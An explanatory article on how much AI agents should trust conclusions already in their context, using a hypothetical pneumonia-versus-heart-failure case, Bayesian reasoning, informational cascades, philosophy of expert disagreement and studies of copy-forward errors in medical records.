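# How much AI agents should rely on earlier conclusions in their context

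## What is an inherited conclusion, and how does it reach an AI agent?

An inherited conclusion is a judgment that is already in an AI agent's context when it starts a task, and that the agent did not reach itself from the evidence in front of it. Examples can include a diagnosis in a patient's record, an answer from another AI system, or an answer the same system gave an hour earlier. Agents often encounter inherited conclusions because people give them partly finished work and developers split long tasks into stages. An agent repeats earlier mistakes if it relies on these conclusions too heavily, but it loses good work if it ignores them.

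In a hypothetical case, a 74-year-old woman comes to an emergency department short of breath, and a physician enters "pneumonia" in her chart. A triage agent, an AI system that sorts incoming patients, reads the chart and writes to a second agent: "74-year-old with pneumonia, please recommend treatment." The chart also shows a raised blood level of BNP, a hormone that the heart releases under strain. Heart failure can fill the lungs with fluid and look much like pneumonia on an X-ray, but it is treated with diuretics (drugs that drain excess fluid), while pneumonia is treated with antibiotics. The second agent therefore has to decide how far to trust the diagnosis it was given.

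### Models, contexts and agents

Both agents run on a language model, a program that continues text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and the model chooses each one based on the tokens before it. The model's context is all the text available to it at that moment, including instructions, documents, messages, search results and its own earlier output. *Context windows*, a documentation page from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, compares the context to a working memory, separate from the model's training data. On many current Claude models the context holds up to a million tokens, though Anthropic adds that accuracy and recall fall as it fills. A turn is either a user's message or the model's reply to it.

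An agent is a large language model (LLM) that takes actions over several steps. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where a tool is any program the model can call. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, divide the loop into observing the surroundings, picking an action, carrying it out and updating memory. A mistake at any of these points can carry over into later rounds. In one of their examples, a web page loads slowly, so the agent believes it is on one person's profile while the screen still shows another's, and its next actions go to the wrong profile.

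Many models also have a reasoning mode, which some papers call thinking, where the model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers. Anthropic's interface returns this reasoning in separate blocks before the answer, so software can keep the answer and drop the reasoning.

### Evidence, conclusions and instructions

A chart reaches the model as one stretch of text, but its entries do different jobs:

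- "BNP 900 pg/mL" is evidence, a record of something that somebody measured or observed.
- "Pneumonia" is a conclusion, what somebody made of the evidence.
- "Start amoxicillin" is an instruction, something for the reader to do.

*From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (2026) makes a similar distinction, using a shop refund as an example. The evidence is what the agent looked up: the order arrived, it has a defect, nobody has refunded it yet, it cost £80, and the refund limit is £100. The decision is that the order qualifies for an £80 refund. The paper also uses the term "premise" for a condition that must stay true for the decision to remain justified. This term is useful because a conclusion can become wrong without anyone changing it. If a colleague issues the refund in the meantime, the sentence "this order qualifies" stays in the context even though it is no longer true.

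The same statement can be both evidence and a conclusion. "Consolidation in the left lower lobe" on an X-ray report is a radiologist's reading of an image, so it is a conclusion about the image and evidence for the diagnosis. For an agent, the practical test of how to classify a statement is whether it can examine what the statement is based on, which here is the image.

Instructions are the easier problem because AI companies have written rules for them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, ranks instructions by their source. The company's own rules outrank a developer's instructions, which outrank a user's. The model should disregard commands in tool results, quoted text and its own earlier replies unless a higher-ranked instruction gives that text some authority. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) takes a similar approach and extends it to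 agents that delegate to each other. When one copy of Claude delegates to another, the second copy should treat the first's messages as it would a developer's or user's. The first copy should treat anything the second sends back, such as "Start amoxicillin", as information rather than an instruction.

None of this determines whether she has pneumonia, since a tool result with no authority to give instructions can still contain a correct diagnosis. Anthropic asks Claude to use "good judgment" about the content of such material. For example, Claude might reasonably trust a well-established programming tool but be more sceptical of a low-quality website. OpenAI has since addressed the question more directly. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an August 2026 revision of the Model Spec that clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises.

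A conclusion is hard to weigh because the reasoning behind it happened elsewhere, and the text seldom shows how much there was. The physician may have listened to the woman's chest, studied the X-ray and heard from her daughter about a week of fever, and typed none of it. Then "pneumonia" could be the most valuable word in the chart, since it reflects evidence the agent has no other way to get. But the chart would look the same if the admission form had required a diagnosis before the X-ray was ready and the physician had picked a likely one from a menu, in which case the word would be worth very little.

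A conclusion can also reflect what its author believed beforehand. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) gave agents identical numerical data in different scenarios, drawn from medicine, election forensics and geopolitical forecasting. The agents affirmed a claim more often when they already thought it likely, and some searched more widely or chose different analyses depending on the framing. A later reader who sees only the verdict cannot tell how much of it came from the data and how much from the prior belief.

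The missing information is the conclusion's provenance: who reached it, when, and from what evidence. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) requires provenance for agents that keep memories, because a first-hand observation deserves different treatment from a claim that an untrusted agent passed along. "Pneumonia (Dr. Lee, 14:10, after examination and X-ray)" would give the second agent much more information for judging the diagnosis than "pneumonia" alone.

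### Conclusions from people and from other agents

A person's conclusion can enter the context in a user's message ("my doctor thinks it's pneumonia"), in an attached document, or in a record that the agent opens with a tool. An entry in a medical record may be older than it looks, since hospital staff sometimes copy text from one note into the next.

Conclusions from other agents often arrive through a handoff, in which one agent passes work to another along with a message or a history. The agent that sends the conclusion is the upstream agent, and the one that gets it is the receiver. In the invented case, these are the triage agent and the treatment agent. The developer chooses how much the receiver sees. According to *Handoffs*, a documentation page for OpenAI's agent-building software, the receiver sees the entire earlier conversation by default, but a developer can add a ready-made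 filter with one line of code to remove tool use from that history. Under the default, the treatment agent would have the chart that the triage agent opened, including the BNP result. With the filter on, it would have little besides the triage agent's sentence about pneumonia, so it could not notice that the BNP result conflicts with that sentence.

A developer can also keep one agent in charge and let it call others as tools. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* recommends this when the main agent should remain responsible for the final answer. The other agents' conclusions return to the main agent as tool results, which tend to be very condensed. In the designs that Anthropic describes, a subagent may work through tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. This compression is meant to keep the main agent's context clear, but it also means that the main agent receives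 mostly conclusions.

### The model's own earlier turns

By default, a model keeps no memory of its earlier conclusions between requests. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that the developer's software sends the full conversation again with every request, so the model's earlier replies come back to it as text labeled "assistant". The label doesn't prove that the model wrote the text, because developers can write assistant messages themselves, which OpenAI's rules also allow. If the treatment agent answered "pneumonia, start amoxicillin" in its first turn, that answer is part of the input to its second turn, along with the physician's note and the triage message.

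By then, the reasoning and evidence behind the answer may no longer be in the context. On older Claude models, including Opus models before version 4.5, the interface removes the thinking from earlier turns and leaves the answers; newer models keep both by default. Developers can also switch on a feature that clears old tool results. According to Anthropic's *Context editing*, once the context passes 100,000 tokens, the feature's default is to replace the oldest results with a placeholder and keep the three most recent, along with the model's own text. Anthropic reasons that the model no longer needs a file or search result once it has processed it. That is a sensible way to save space, and the reasoning holds as long as the model processed the result correctly.

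Compaction goes further by replacing the history with a summary when it grows too long. The model, or a second one, writes the summary. In Anthropic's illustration, a conversation of nearly 100,000 tokens shrinks to two or three thousand, and a line such as "Found 3 deprecated dependencies" replaces fifty-two files in the context. Under the standard prompt, the summary should include decisions made and next steps as well as facts. On a long enough task this happens repeatedly, and each new summary is based partly on the previous one, as *RECAP* (2026) describes formally. A guess in the first summary can therefore reach the third with nothing left to check it against.

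Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, measured how much of this material has any basis. They took 667 summaries that a widely used compaction prompt produced on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated phone and office apps, and checked each of the 26,881 entries for any support in the tool outputs or the previous summary.

| Section of the summary | Entries without a source |
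|---|---|
| Exact identifiers | 3.4% |
| Constraints and rules | 11.1% |
| Decisions | 21.0% |
| Open to-dos | 67.7% |
| Pending user requests | 86.1% |

An automated judge labelled the entries and erred towards "no source", so Min and Chen treat the figures as upper limits. An entry without a source is not necessarily wrong, since even a sensible plan has no source in a tool output. Still, copied values can almost always be traced to a source and interpretations often cannot, which fits the distinction between evidence and conclusions.

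Min and Chen then traced failed runs back to the action that caused each failure. In 29 of 35, the agent was carrying out a specific summary entry, and only four of those 29 entries had support. In one task, a user wanted to answer a friend's request for certain film titles. The summary listed this as a to-do to send the friend the list of films, and the agent sent every title in the user's note. A conclusion about what the user meant had become an instruction. The count shows that agents act on such entries, but it does not measure how risky the entries are, because Min and Chen worked back from failures and successful runs presumably follow summary entries too.

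There is also some evidence that agents do worse when they lose the grounds for a conclusion. *Semantic Context Handoff with On-Demand Evidence for Long-Horizon Agents* (Zheng, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps an agent's current beliefs in a short list and stores the underlying observations separately, with links between the two. If the agent diagnoses a fault at step 6, makes a repair, and sees a test fail at step 24, the system can bring back the original observation from step 6 so that the agent can reconsider the diagnosis itself. A version that recovered evidence only for beliefs still in use succeeded on 80.0% of 150 software-repair tasks. Making the evidence behind finished work recoverable too raised the success rate to 86.9%.

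### Two opposite errors

One way the treatment agent can go wrong is through deference, which means moving its answer toward "pneumonia" because the word is there. If the woman has heart failure, the agent then recommends antibiotics and her lungs keep filling with fluid. An override is a case where an inherited conclusion displaces a correct answer. This case is an override if the agent would have recognised heart failure from the blood test alone but misses it after seeing the diagnosis.

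Now suppose she does have pneumonia, and the physician knew it from an examination that was never recorded in the chart. An agent that distrusts diagnoses disregards this one, sees the raised BNP, and recommends diuretics for a patient who needs antibiotics. It has rejected a correct diagnosis, though its reasoning from the evidence it could see may have been sound.

A rule against one error makes the other more likely. "Never rely on a diagnosis you cannot confirm from the chart" protects the woman with heart failure but harms the woman with pneumonia. "Keep the physician's diagnosis unless the chart refutes it" has the opposite effect, because a raised BNP does not refute pneumonia. The agent cannot choose the rule to suit the patient, because the text it receives may be identical for both women.

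A self-assessment that is usually right can still do more harm than good when it is used to veto an agent's conclusions. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) gives a constructed example. An agent reaches 1,000 conclusions, of which 100 are well-founded, and keeps or drops each one according to a signal of its own. A self-assessment that does not use this signal judges the same conclusions by a visible feature, A. Of the 60 conclusions with A, 40 are well-founded; of the 940 without it, 60 are. Accepting every conclusion with A and rejecting the rest gives the right verdict 920 times in 1,000. But a veto only matters when the assessment rejects a conclusion that the agent has kept. There are 101 such cases, and in 57 of them the veto would discard a well-founded conclusion.

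The same selection effect would apply in the emergency department. A treatment agent overrules the physician only when the two disagree, and they will disagree most often when one knows something the other does not. If the physician is usually the one with the extra information, a competent agent with a veto could still do harm. If the physician was careless or the diagnosis was picked from a menu, the veto would be more likely to help.

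The agent can instead go back to the evidence and work the answer out again without relying on the earlier verdict, which is called re-derivation. This takes time, and it requires that the evidence still be available and that the agent look in the right place. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, gave agents inherited beliefs with links to the evidence behind them, and limited how many links they could open. Agents allowed two inspections chose the path to the constraint that mattered in 17.0% of episodes, compared with 88.7% when they were allowed four of a possible six. A treatment agent limited to two look-ups might check the allergy list and the dosing guide, both reasonable choices before prescribing an antibiotic, and never open the blood results.

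## How much weight does an earlier verdict deserve in principle?

An agent that is given a diagnosis of pneumonia and can make only two look-ups has to decide whether to use one to check the diagnosis. To decide, it needs to estimate how likely the diagnosis is to be right. It can do this by treating the diagnosis like a positive test result, which is more common in patients who have the disease than in patients who do not.

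### A verdict as evidence

The weight of the verdict depends on two rates. The hit rate is how often the physician writes "pneumonia" for patients who have it, and the false-alarm rate is how often the physician writes it for patients who do not. Suppose these are 80% and 10%, and that 20% of patients who arrive short of breath have pneumonia (all three figures are invented). Out of 1,000 such patients, 200 have pneumonia, and the physician writes it in 160 of their charts. The physician also writes it in the charts of 80 of the 800 patients without pneumonia. The diagnosis is therefore correct in 160 of the 240 charts that contain it, so an agent that reads it should raise its probability of pneumonia from 20% to 67%.

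The calculation is shorter with odds. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds before the evidence by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Here the ratio is 80% divided by 10%, or 8. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and multiplying by 8 gives odds of 2 to 1, or a probability of 67%.

A high hit rate alone doesn't justify giving a verdict much weight. If the admission form leads the physician to pick pneumonia for 80% of all breathless patients, regardless of what they have, the ratio is 1 and the agent should keep its estimate at 20%. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, a philosophy paper on how laypeople can choose between experts, cites a case that may be similar. In published reports on new cancer drugs, 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of studies with pharmaceutical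 sponsors. If half of the companies' drugs deserved an unfavourable conclusion, the company-sponsored studies missed at least nine in ten of those, and a favourable conclusion would barely change the odds that a drug deserved it. The companies may have had better drugs, in which case the false-alarm rate would be lower.

An agent seldom knows these rates. Goldman suggests that a track record may be the best guide, and explains how someone without expertise could check one. Few people today can say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will know. Many diagnoses can also be checked later, by the patient's response to treatment or by another test. A hospital could use such cases to estimate a physician's rates, and a developer could do the same for an upstream agent.

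### Copies and second opinions

Suppose the chart now contains "pneumonia" twice, in notes by two physicians. If the second physician examined the woman separately and has the same error rates as the first, the odds rise by another factor of eight, to 16 to 1, or 94%. If the second physician copied the first note, the agent has learned nothing new and should stay at 67%. Now suppose a chest CT scan comes back clear, and a clear scan is a tenth as likely in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.1.

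| Probability of pneumonia | Second note recognised as a copy | Copy counted as independent |
|---|---|---|
| After the first note | 67% | 67% |
| After the second note | 67% | 94% |
| After the clear scan | 17% | 62% |

Before the scan, both agents would have treated pneumonia, so double counting made no visible difference. After it, the agent that double counted continues antibiotics, while the other looks for another diagnosis. Double counting makes an agent overconfident, so it takes more contrary evidence to change its conclusion. An agent can also make the reverse mistake. If it dismisses a real second opinion as a copy, it will put the probability of pneumonia at 17% when it should be 62%.

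Goldman proves the point about copies in general. The likelihood ratio for two matching verdicts is the ratio for the first multiplied by a fraction. That fraction is the chance that the second source agrees with the first when the first is right, divided by the chance that it agrees when the first is wrong. A copyist always agrees, so the fraction is 1. It is also 1 for a source that agrees 80% of the time whether or not the first is right, so a source that sometimes disagrees is not necessarily independent. The second verdict supports the first only if its source is less likely to agree when the first is wrong. If it agrees with 95% of correct verdicts and 50% of wrong ones, the fraction is 1.9, and the probability of pneumonia rises from 67% to 79%.

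A second physician can meet this condition by examining the patient separately. Goldman also allows a second source to meet it by hearing the reasons for the first verdict, thinking of objections that the first source had not considered, and finding that they fail. So an opinion can still have value if its author read the earlier note, but the agent needs some sign that this author was prepared to disagree.

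### What the source knew, and when

These ratios treat the verdict as the only evidence, but the agent also has the chart, so it should ask what the verdict adds to the chart. The verdict adds nothing if the agent has all of the physician's evidence and judges it as well as anyone could. An agent that sometimes misreads evidence can still use the verdict to check its own reasoning, provided it and the physician do not make the same mistakes. The verdict adds most when the physician examined the patient and the agent cannot.

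Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, distinguishes deferring to a person's information from deferring to their judgment. In one example, a competent weather forecaster puts the chance of rain at 5%, but the listener has been secretly seeding the clouds. The listener should use the probability the forecaster would give if she knew about the seeding, rather than adopt the 5% or ignore it. Likewise, if the physician wrote "pneumonia" before the blood results came back, the treatment agent should ask what that physician would write after seeing a BNP of 900. Elga also imagines a forecaster who has plenty of data but is drunk. An agent with a source like that would do better to get the data.

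A verdict also loses value with age if what it describes can change. Suppose the diagnosis is a month old, and there is a 50% chance that the woman has recovered from that illness and is breathless today for a new reason, which is pneumonia 20% of the time. The probability that she has pneumonia today is half of 67% plus half of 20%, or 43%. The old verdict now has a likelihood ratio of about 3 instead of 8, and the ratio approaches 1 as it becomes more certain that her illness is new. An old record of her blood group would not lose value this way, because blood groups rarely change.

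### How careful readers can settle on a wrong answer

Readers also write verdicts that later readers see. Two economics papers from 1992 showed that a line of people who each see the earlier verdicts can go wrong even if every one of them reasons correctly.

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives the example of two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone initially thinks A has a 51% chance of being better. A hundred people arrive one at a time, each with an equally reliable private tip, and each can see where the others went but not what tips they had. Ninety-nine of the tips favour B, but the person whose tip favours A arrives first and goes to A. The next person works out what that tip must have been. It cancels her own tip for B, so she falls back on the initial 51% and goes to A too. She would have gone there whatever her tip was, so her choice gives no information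 about it. The next person is therefore in the same position she was in, and so on until all hundred are at A.

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) defines an informational cascade as a situation in which people do best by following those before them, regardless of their own information. Its model can be used to calculate how often a cascade goes wrong. Suppose that pneumonia and heart failure are equally likely and that the patient in fact has heart failure. Doctors see her one after another. Each makes one private finding, which points to the right diagnosis two times in three, and can read the earlier diagnoses but not the findings behind them.

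1. Dr. Adams has only her own finding and follows it.
2. Dr. Brown infers Adams's finding from her diagnosis. If his own finding agrees, he repeats her diagnosis. If it conflicts, the two cancel out and he tosses a coin.
3. If Adams and Brown gave different diagnoses, Dr. Clark can tell that their findings conflicted. She is back at even odds, and the process restarts with her in Adams's position.
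4. If Adams and Brown agreed, Clark follows them whatever she finds. Adams's diagnosis has a likelihood ratio of 2. Brown's agreement has a ratio of only 1.25, because he may have tossed a coin. Together they make 2.5, which outweighs a contrary finding of Clark's, worth 2 in the other direction.
5. Every later doctor knows that Clark would have agreed in any case, learns nothing from her diagnosis, and follows as she did.

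Adams is wrong with probability 1/3. If she is, Brown joins her with probability 2/3, because a third of the time his own finding is wrong, and another third of the time it is right but he loses the coin toss. Both are therefore wrong with probability 2/9. By the same reasoning, both are right with probability 2/3 × 5/6, or 5/9. In the remaining 2/9 of cases they disagree and the process restarts, which doesn't change the ratio between the two outcomes. The line settles on the wrong diagnosis with probability 2/9 ÷ (2/9 + 5/9), or 2/7.

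The paper's general formula gives the same result. If p is the chance that a private finding is right, the probability of a wrong cascade in a long line is (p − 2)(p − 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)]. At p = 2/3, this is (4/9) / (14/9) = 2/7, or about 29%.

A doctor working alone would be wrong 33% of the time. Reading everyone else's diagnosis lowers her error rate by about five percentage points, whereas pooling the private findings of a hundred doctors would lower it to less than 0.1%. An outsider who sees a hundred identical diagnoses in the chart should be only 71% sure that the diagnosis is right. Ninety-eight of them have a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning they were equally likely whether the diagnosis was right or wrong, so they add no evidence.

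The two papers also suggest ways to avoid this. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare their model with one in which people see each other's private signals as well as their actions. In that version, a long enough run of contrary signals eventually changes the group's choice. They also suggest that a patient who wants a second opinion may do well to withhold the first from the second doctor. Banerjee similarly finds that large groups do better on average if the first few people cannot see anyone else's choice. In the model of Bikhchandani and colleagues, making the first person slightly more accurate than the rest, rather than slightly less, leaves everyone from the third person on worse off, because the second person then simply copies the first. A developer who puts the strongest model at the start of a chain of agents may likewise make the later agents less accurate.

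Herding also depends on verdicts being too coarse to show the evidence behind them. Banerjee describes a variant in which each person reports a best numerical guess, and the guesses converge on the truth. Agents therefore have a reason to pass on "pneumonia, 67%" instead of just "pneumonia", although the number helps only if it reflects the evidence.

Cascades are easy to break because the whole line relies on a couple of early findings. In the model of Bikhchandani and colleagues, public evidence slightly weaker than one private finding can be enough to make the next person use her own information again. When private findings are right three times in four, a line of a thousand people ends up in the correct cascade 81% of the time. This rises to 98% if about ten extra findings become public along the way.

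All of this assumes that readers know the people before them may have been copying. A reader who treated each diagnosis as independent would become almost certain after a few of them. Only experiments can show whether a language model accounts for possible copying or treats each diagnosis as independent.

### Should an expert's verdict replace the reader's own reasons?

The agent may be worse at weighing a verdict than the source that gave it. Some philosophers conclude that someone who has identified a real expert should accept the expert's verdict rather than weigh it. Lackey (2018) describes this view in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* in order to reject it. Its main defender is Linda Zagzebski, who adapted it from Joseph Raz's work on political authority. On their account, an authority's verdict replaces a person's other reasons. For example, a driver who stops at a red light because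 the law requires it does not weigh the law against being late for work.

Raz's argument is about track records. Suppose there are two possible diagnoses, the physician is right in 90% of cases and the agent in 70%, and their errors are unrelated. In 1,000 cases they disagree 340 times, and the physician is right in 270 of those. An agent that always defers gets 900 cases right. An agent that follows its own diagnosis in a third of the disagreements, with no skill at choosing which, gets about 833. Zagzebski adds evidence from experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and the subject has to predict the colour. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People tend to choose green only 75% of the time and are right about 63% of the time.

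Lackey replies that the argument does not require anyone to set their own reasons aside, since a person who gave the expert's word enough weight to follow it every time would have the same record. Someone who follows the expert except when they know the expert is wrong will do better than someone who always agrees. In the example above, suppose the agent overrules the physician in 60 of the 340 disagreements and is right in 40 of those 60. Its total rises from 900 to 920. The dispute over track records therefore depends on whether the agent's overrulings are right more than half the time. An agent with good general accuracy can still fail that test, as in the earlier example of the self-assessment with a veto.

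Lackey also argues that a person who has set their own reasons aside cannot notice when a verdict is absurd. Zagzebski accepts that a patient may stop trusting a physician who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour. Lackey thinks this concedes the point, because the patient can only recognise the prescription as absurd by comparing it with what they already know.

Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* offers what seems to be a better argument for replacement, based on double counting. Suppose the physician has already taken the BNP result into account and puts the probability of pneumonia at 67%. An agent that adopts the 67% and then lowers it because of the BNP result counts the same evidence twice and moves away from the estimate of someone with better judgment. Grundmann limits the argument to cases where the reader has no reason to think that they have relevant evidence the expert lacks, that the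 expert relied on considerations from outside the field, or that the evidence allows more than one reasonable answer.

Grundmann answers that when a verdict seems absurd to someone outside the field, that impression is a poor guide to whether it is false. For example, if a rope fits tightly around the equator and somebody adds 12 metres to it, most people expect the gap between rope and ground to be close to zero, but it is 1.9 metres. A layperson can still reject an expert's verdict on grounds that need no expertise, such as the fact that most other experts disagree.

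Where Grundmann's conditions hold, the two views should lead to the same answer. The expert's verdict already reflects the evidence the expert weighed properly, so an agent that weighs everything correctly reaches the same verdict. If the agent has a test result that arrived after the diagnosis, the first condition fails and the agent has to weigh the result together with the diagnosis. This is hard when the chart does not show whether the physician had seen the result, because the agent cannot tell whether lowering its probability for the diagnosis would correct an omission or count the result twice. The philosophical debate has moved on to related questions. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025), for example, asks what duties people would still have towards those who know better if the replacement view were given up.

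In another of Lackey's examples, an oncologist, Matilda, is away when a patient's scans arrive. A competent colleague reads them and has time to tell her only that the diagnosis is pancreatic cancer. Matilda then gives the patient this diagnosis as his specialist. Lackey thinks Matilda may well know the diagnosis is true but is in no position to assert it as an expert, because she couldn't answer any questions about it. An agent is in the same position when it hands off a conclusion as its own finding without knowing the reasons for it.

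### Judging a verdict one disagrees with

Suppose the treatment agent has read the blood results, concluded that the woman has heart failure, and then found "pneumonia" in the chart. It could reason that because she has heart failure, the physician is wrong and the chart diagnosis can be ignored. The agent would then be using its own conclusion to dismiss the evidence against it. *From Independence to Conciliationism* calls such reasoning blatantly question-begging, even though the paper is critical of attempts to build a theory of disagreement on this point.

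*Disagreement, Question-Begging, and Epistemic Self-Criticism* (Christensen, 2011) defends a requirement meant to prevent this. A person should judge how credible an opposing opinion is independently of their own initial reasoning on the disputed matter. For the treatment agent, independent grounds would include the time of the note, whether the physician examined the patient, and how often that physician's diagnoses are right. The BNP result is part of the disputed reasoning, so the agent cannot also use it to rate the physician.

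Elga argues for a similar requirement using the example of two friends who watch a series of horse races and sometimes disagree about which horse won. Each starts out considering the other an equally good judge. If one of them were entitled to be 70% confident of being right in each disagreement, then after enough disagreements that friend could be nearly certain of being the better judge, without ever learning the result of a race. Elga considers this absurd and infers that each friend should stay at 50%. An agent would make the same mistake if it rated an upstream agent by how often the two agreed rather than by confirmed outcomes.

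The requirement does leave room for confidence. When two friends split the bill for a modest dinner and one gets $28 each while the other gets $280, the first can reasonably think the other has made a mistake. Elga's explanation is that, if asked beforehand about a disagreement in which the other's answer looked ridiculous, the first friend would presumably have said that the other was probably wrong. A treatment agent could likewise give little weight to a diagnosis of pneumonia in a chart that describes only a broken wrist.

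Christensen calls views that let people keep their confidence in the face of disagreement "steadfast" and views that require extensive revision "conciliatory". The best argument for steadfast views, which Elga discusses and attributes to Kelly, is that the two parties are not in the same position if one of them has read the evidence correctly. That party has good reason for its conclusion and should keep it, while the other should change. Steadfast views also avoid an awkward consequence of giving an equal's opinion the same weight as one's own, since people who did so would have to suspend judgment on most questions that divide their well-informed friends. But an agent that has misread a blood test is just as confident as one that has read it correctly, so it cannot apply the rule "stay firm if you are right". It can apply the requirement of independent grounds, because it can look up whether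 it has such grounds.

### When to check

An agent that has estimated the chance that a verdict is right can work out whether to re-derive it. Let q be that chance. Let d be the chance that checking fixes a wrong verdict and f the chance that it spoils a right one. Let L be the loss from ending up with a wrong verdict and c the cost of the check. Checking is worthwhile if

(1 − q)dL > qfL + c.

The left side is the expected gain from errors the check fixes, and the right side is the expected loss from correct verdicts it spoils, plus the cost of the check. If L differs between the two kinds of error, for instance because untreated heart failure is more dangerous than untreated pneumonia, the formula needs two values of L.

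Take d = 0.6, f = 0.05, L = 100 and c = 1. If the verdict is 90% likely to be right, the gain from checking is 6 and the loss is 5.5, so checking is barely worthwhile. At 95%, the gain is 3 and the loss is 5.75, so the agent should accept the verdict without checking. The gain and loss are equal at about 91%.

Double counting can lead an agent to skip a check that is worth making. An agent that is 67% sure of pneumonia gains 15.7 on balance by checking. If it mistakes a copied note for a second opinion, its confidence rises to 94%, which is above the break-even point, so it skips the check.

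With these values of d and f, checking does more harm than good when the earlier verdict is more than 92% likely to be correct, even if the check is free. Higher stakes don't change this, because L multiplies both the errors fixed and the errors introduced. A check that spoils fewer correct verdicts is more useful. Reducing f from 0.05 to 0.01 raises the break-even point from 91% to 97%. If f is 0.2, as it might be for an agent that cannot see what the physician found on examination, the break-even point falls to 74%.

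Both d and f depend on how the agent checks. If it reads the verdict first and then looks for support, it will probably miss more errors, which lowers d. Telling it to disregard the verdict may not be enough, since models often fail to ignore a bad message in their context. Asking the physician could improve both numbers. If that raised d to 0.9 and cut f to 0.01, then asking about a verdict that is 90% likely to be right would be worthwhile at a cost of up to 8.1, about eight times the cost of rereading the chart.

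## What happens when conclusions are copied forward in medical records?

Copy-forward means reusing text from an earlier medical note in a new one. Doctors have done this for as long as there have been charts, and electronic records have made it easier to do and possible to measure. A large share of the text in hospital records is copied, so an agent that reads "pneumonia" twice in a chart needs to know whether the second note is a copy.

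### How a progress note is put together

A progress note is the entry a hospital team writes about a patient each day. It covers the patient's symptoms, physical examination, test results and images, and ends with an "assessment and plan", where the team states what it thinks is wrong and what it intends to do. Most of the note's conclusions are in this last part.

A doctor types or dictates some of the text in a medical note. Templates fill in other parts automatically, such as the latest blood results, and the doctor copies the rest from elsewhere in the chart, sometimes including the whole of yesterday's note. Epic, a widely used record system, logs the source of every character. *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation* (Grattan, Florig and colleagues, 2026) used this log to analyse 60,127 notes from one intensive care unit between 2017 and 2022. In notes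 by residents (doctors in training), copied text made up 50% of the characters, templates 34%, and typing or dictation 16%. The copied share rose from 42% in 2017 to 56% in 2022, while the typed or dictated share fell from 18% to 9%. Residents produced a note for each patient every day, and the median note was about three and a half single-spaced pages.

Other hospitals have similar levels of repetition. Zhang, Pakhomov and colleagues (2017) estimated in *Detecting clinically relevant new information in clinical notes across specialties and settings* that 68% of the sentences in inpatient notes and 61% in outpatient notes added nothing new, based on the records of 500 transplant patients. They also report that clinicians mostly copy from the most recent note. An error in Monday's note can therefore reach Thursday's through the notes in between. A correction can spread the same way if someone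 makes it in the text that the next clinician copies.

Clinicians give time, billing and continuity of care as reasons for copying. Billing makes notes long, and copying yesterday's note is the easiest way to produce a long one today. For *Electronic Health Record Workflows in Acute Care Surgery* (Lee, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026), a surgeon and a sociologist spent about 100 hours watching surgical teams use their records. One senior surgeon told them that a skin examination "doesn't count" towards the requirements unless it appears as a separate item in the note. Clinicians mention lack of time most often, but Grattan and colleagues found only a very weak correlation (0.07) between how many notes a resident wrote in a day and the share of copied text in them, so residents seem to copy on quiet days too.

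### How a tentative diagnosis hardens

Diagnosis momentum occurs when clinicians come to treat a tentative diagnosis as certain as it passes from note to note. Suppose an emergency physician writes "possible pneumonia, BNP pending". The evening doctor shortens this to "pneumonia" and starts antibiotics. The next morning's note reads "pneumonia, day 2 of antibiotics". A reader on the third day sees the diagnosis in three notes, along with a treatment that seems to confirm it, but all of it comes from one guess made before the BNP blood test came back.

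The case report *Functional Neurological Symptom Disorder Obscured by Incomplete Diagnostic Communication* (2026) describes a patient whose symptoms came from a functional disorder, in which the nervous system works abnormally without the damage that doctors first suspected. An earlier work-up had suggested an autoimmune nerve disease. Later clinicians trusted that suggestion, and the patient received high-dose steroids for an unconfirmed disease. The patient had no recorded side effects from the steroids, but trusting a tentative diagnosis can delay the search for a functional cause.

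Sometimes the copied diagnosis was never made in the first place. *Sloppy and Paste* (Hirschtick, 2012) describes a 78-year-old man who came to an emergency department with chest pain. His chart listed a history of "PE", which the physician read as pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, and the physician ordered a CT scan to look for another. The patient said he had never had a clot. The physician searched the record and found that the letters first appeared nearly ten years earlier, where they stood for "physical examination". Somebody had probably pasted them under past medical history, and other clinicians carried them forward for years. The physician corrected the chart, but Hirschtick points out that it now had many entries listing the clot and only one saying it never happened, so a later reader who counted mentions would still get it wrong.

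### How often is copied text wrong?

Grattan and colleagues also checked copied text for errors by hand. They randomly selected 180 notes written by residents in 2022 and excluded seven because the patient had left the unit that day. A reviewer then compared the copied text in the other 173 with medication records, radiology reports, signed orders and consultants' recommendations. The reviewer found 521 errors, with at least one in 149 of the notes (86%).

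| Type of error | Number | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 320 | 61% | An order for ampicillin is in place, but the plan leaves it out |
| Commission | 143 | 28% | The note says the team is withholding quetiapine, but the patient is still getting it |
| Out of date | 58 | 11% | The note says the team is stopping dobutamine, a heart drug, but the team has since restarted it |

One resident copied "No new imaging" from a two-day-old note, although the patient had had two imaging studies in the previous 24 hours to check the position of a line and a feeding tube. Grattan and colleagues count this as an error of commission because the note contradicts what was done. But the statement may well have been true when it was first written, so the 11% probably understates how many errors came from outdated text.

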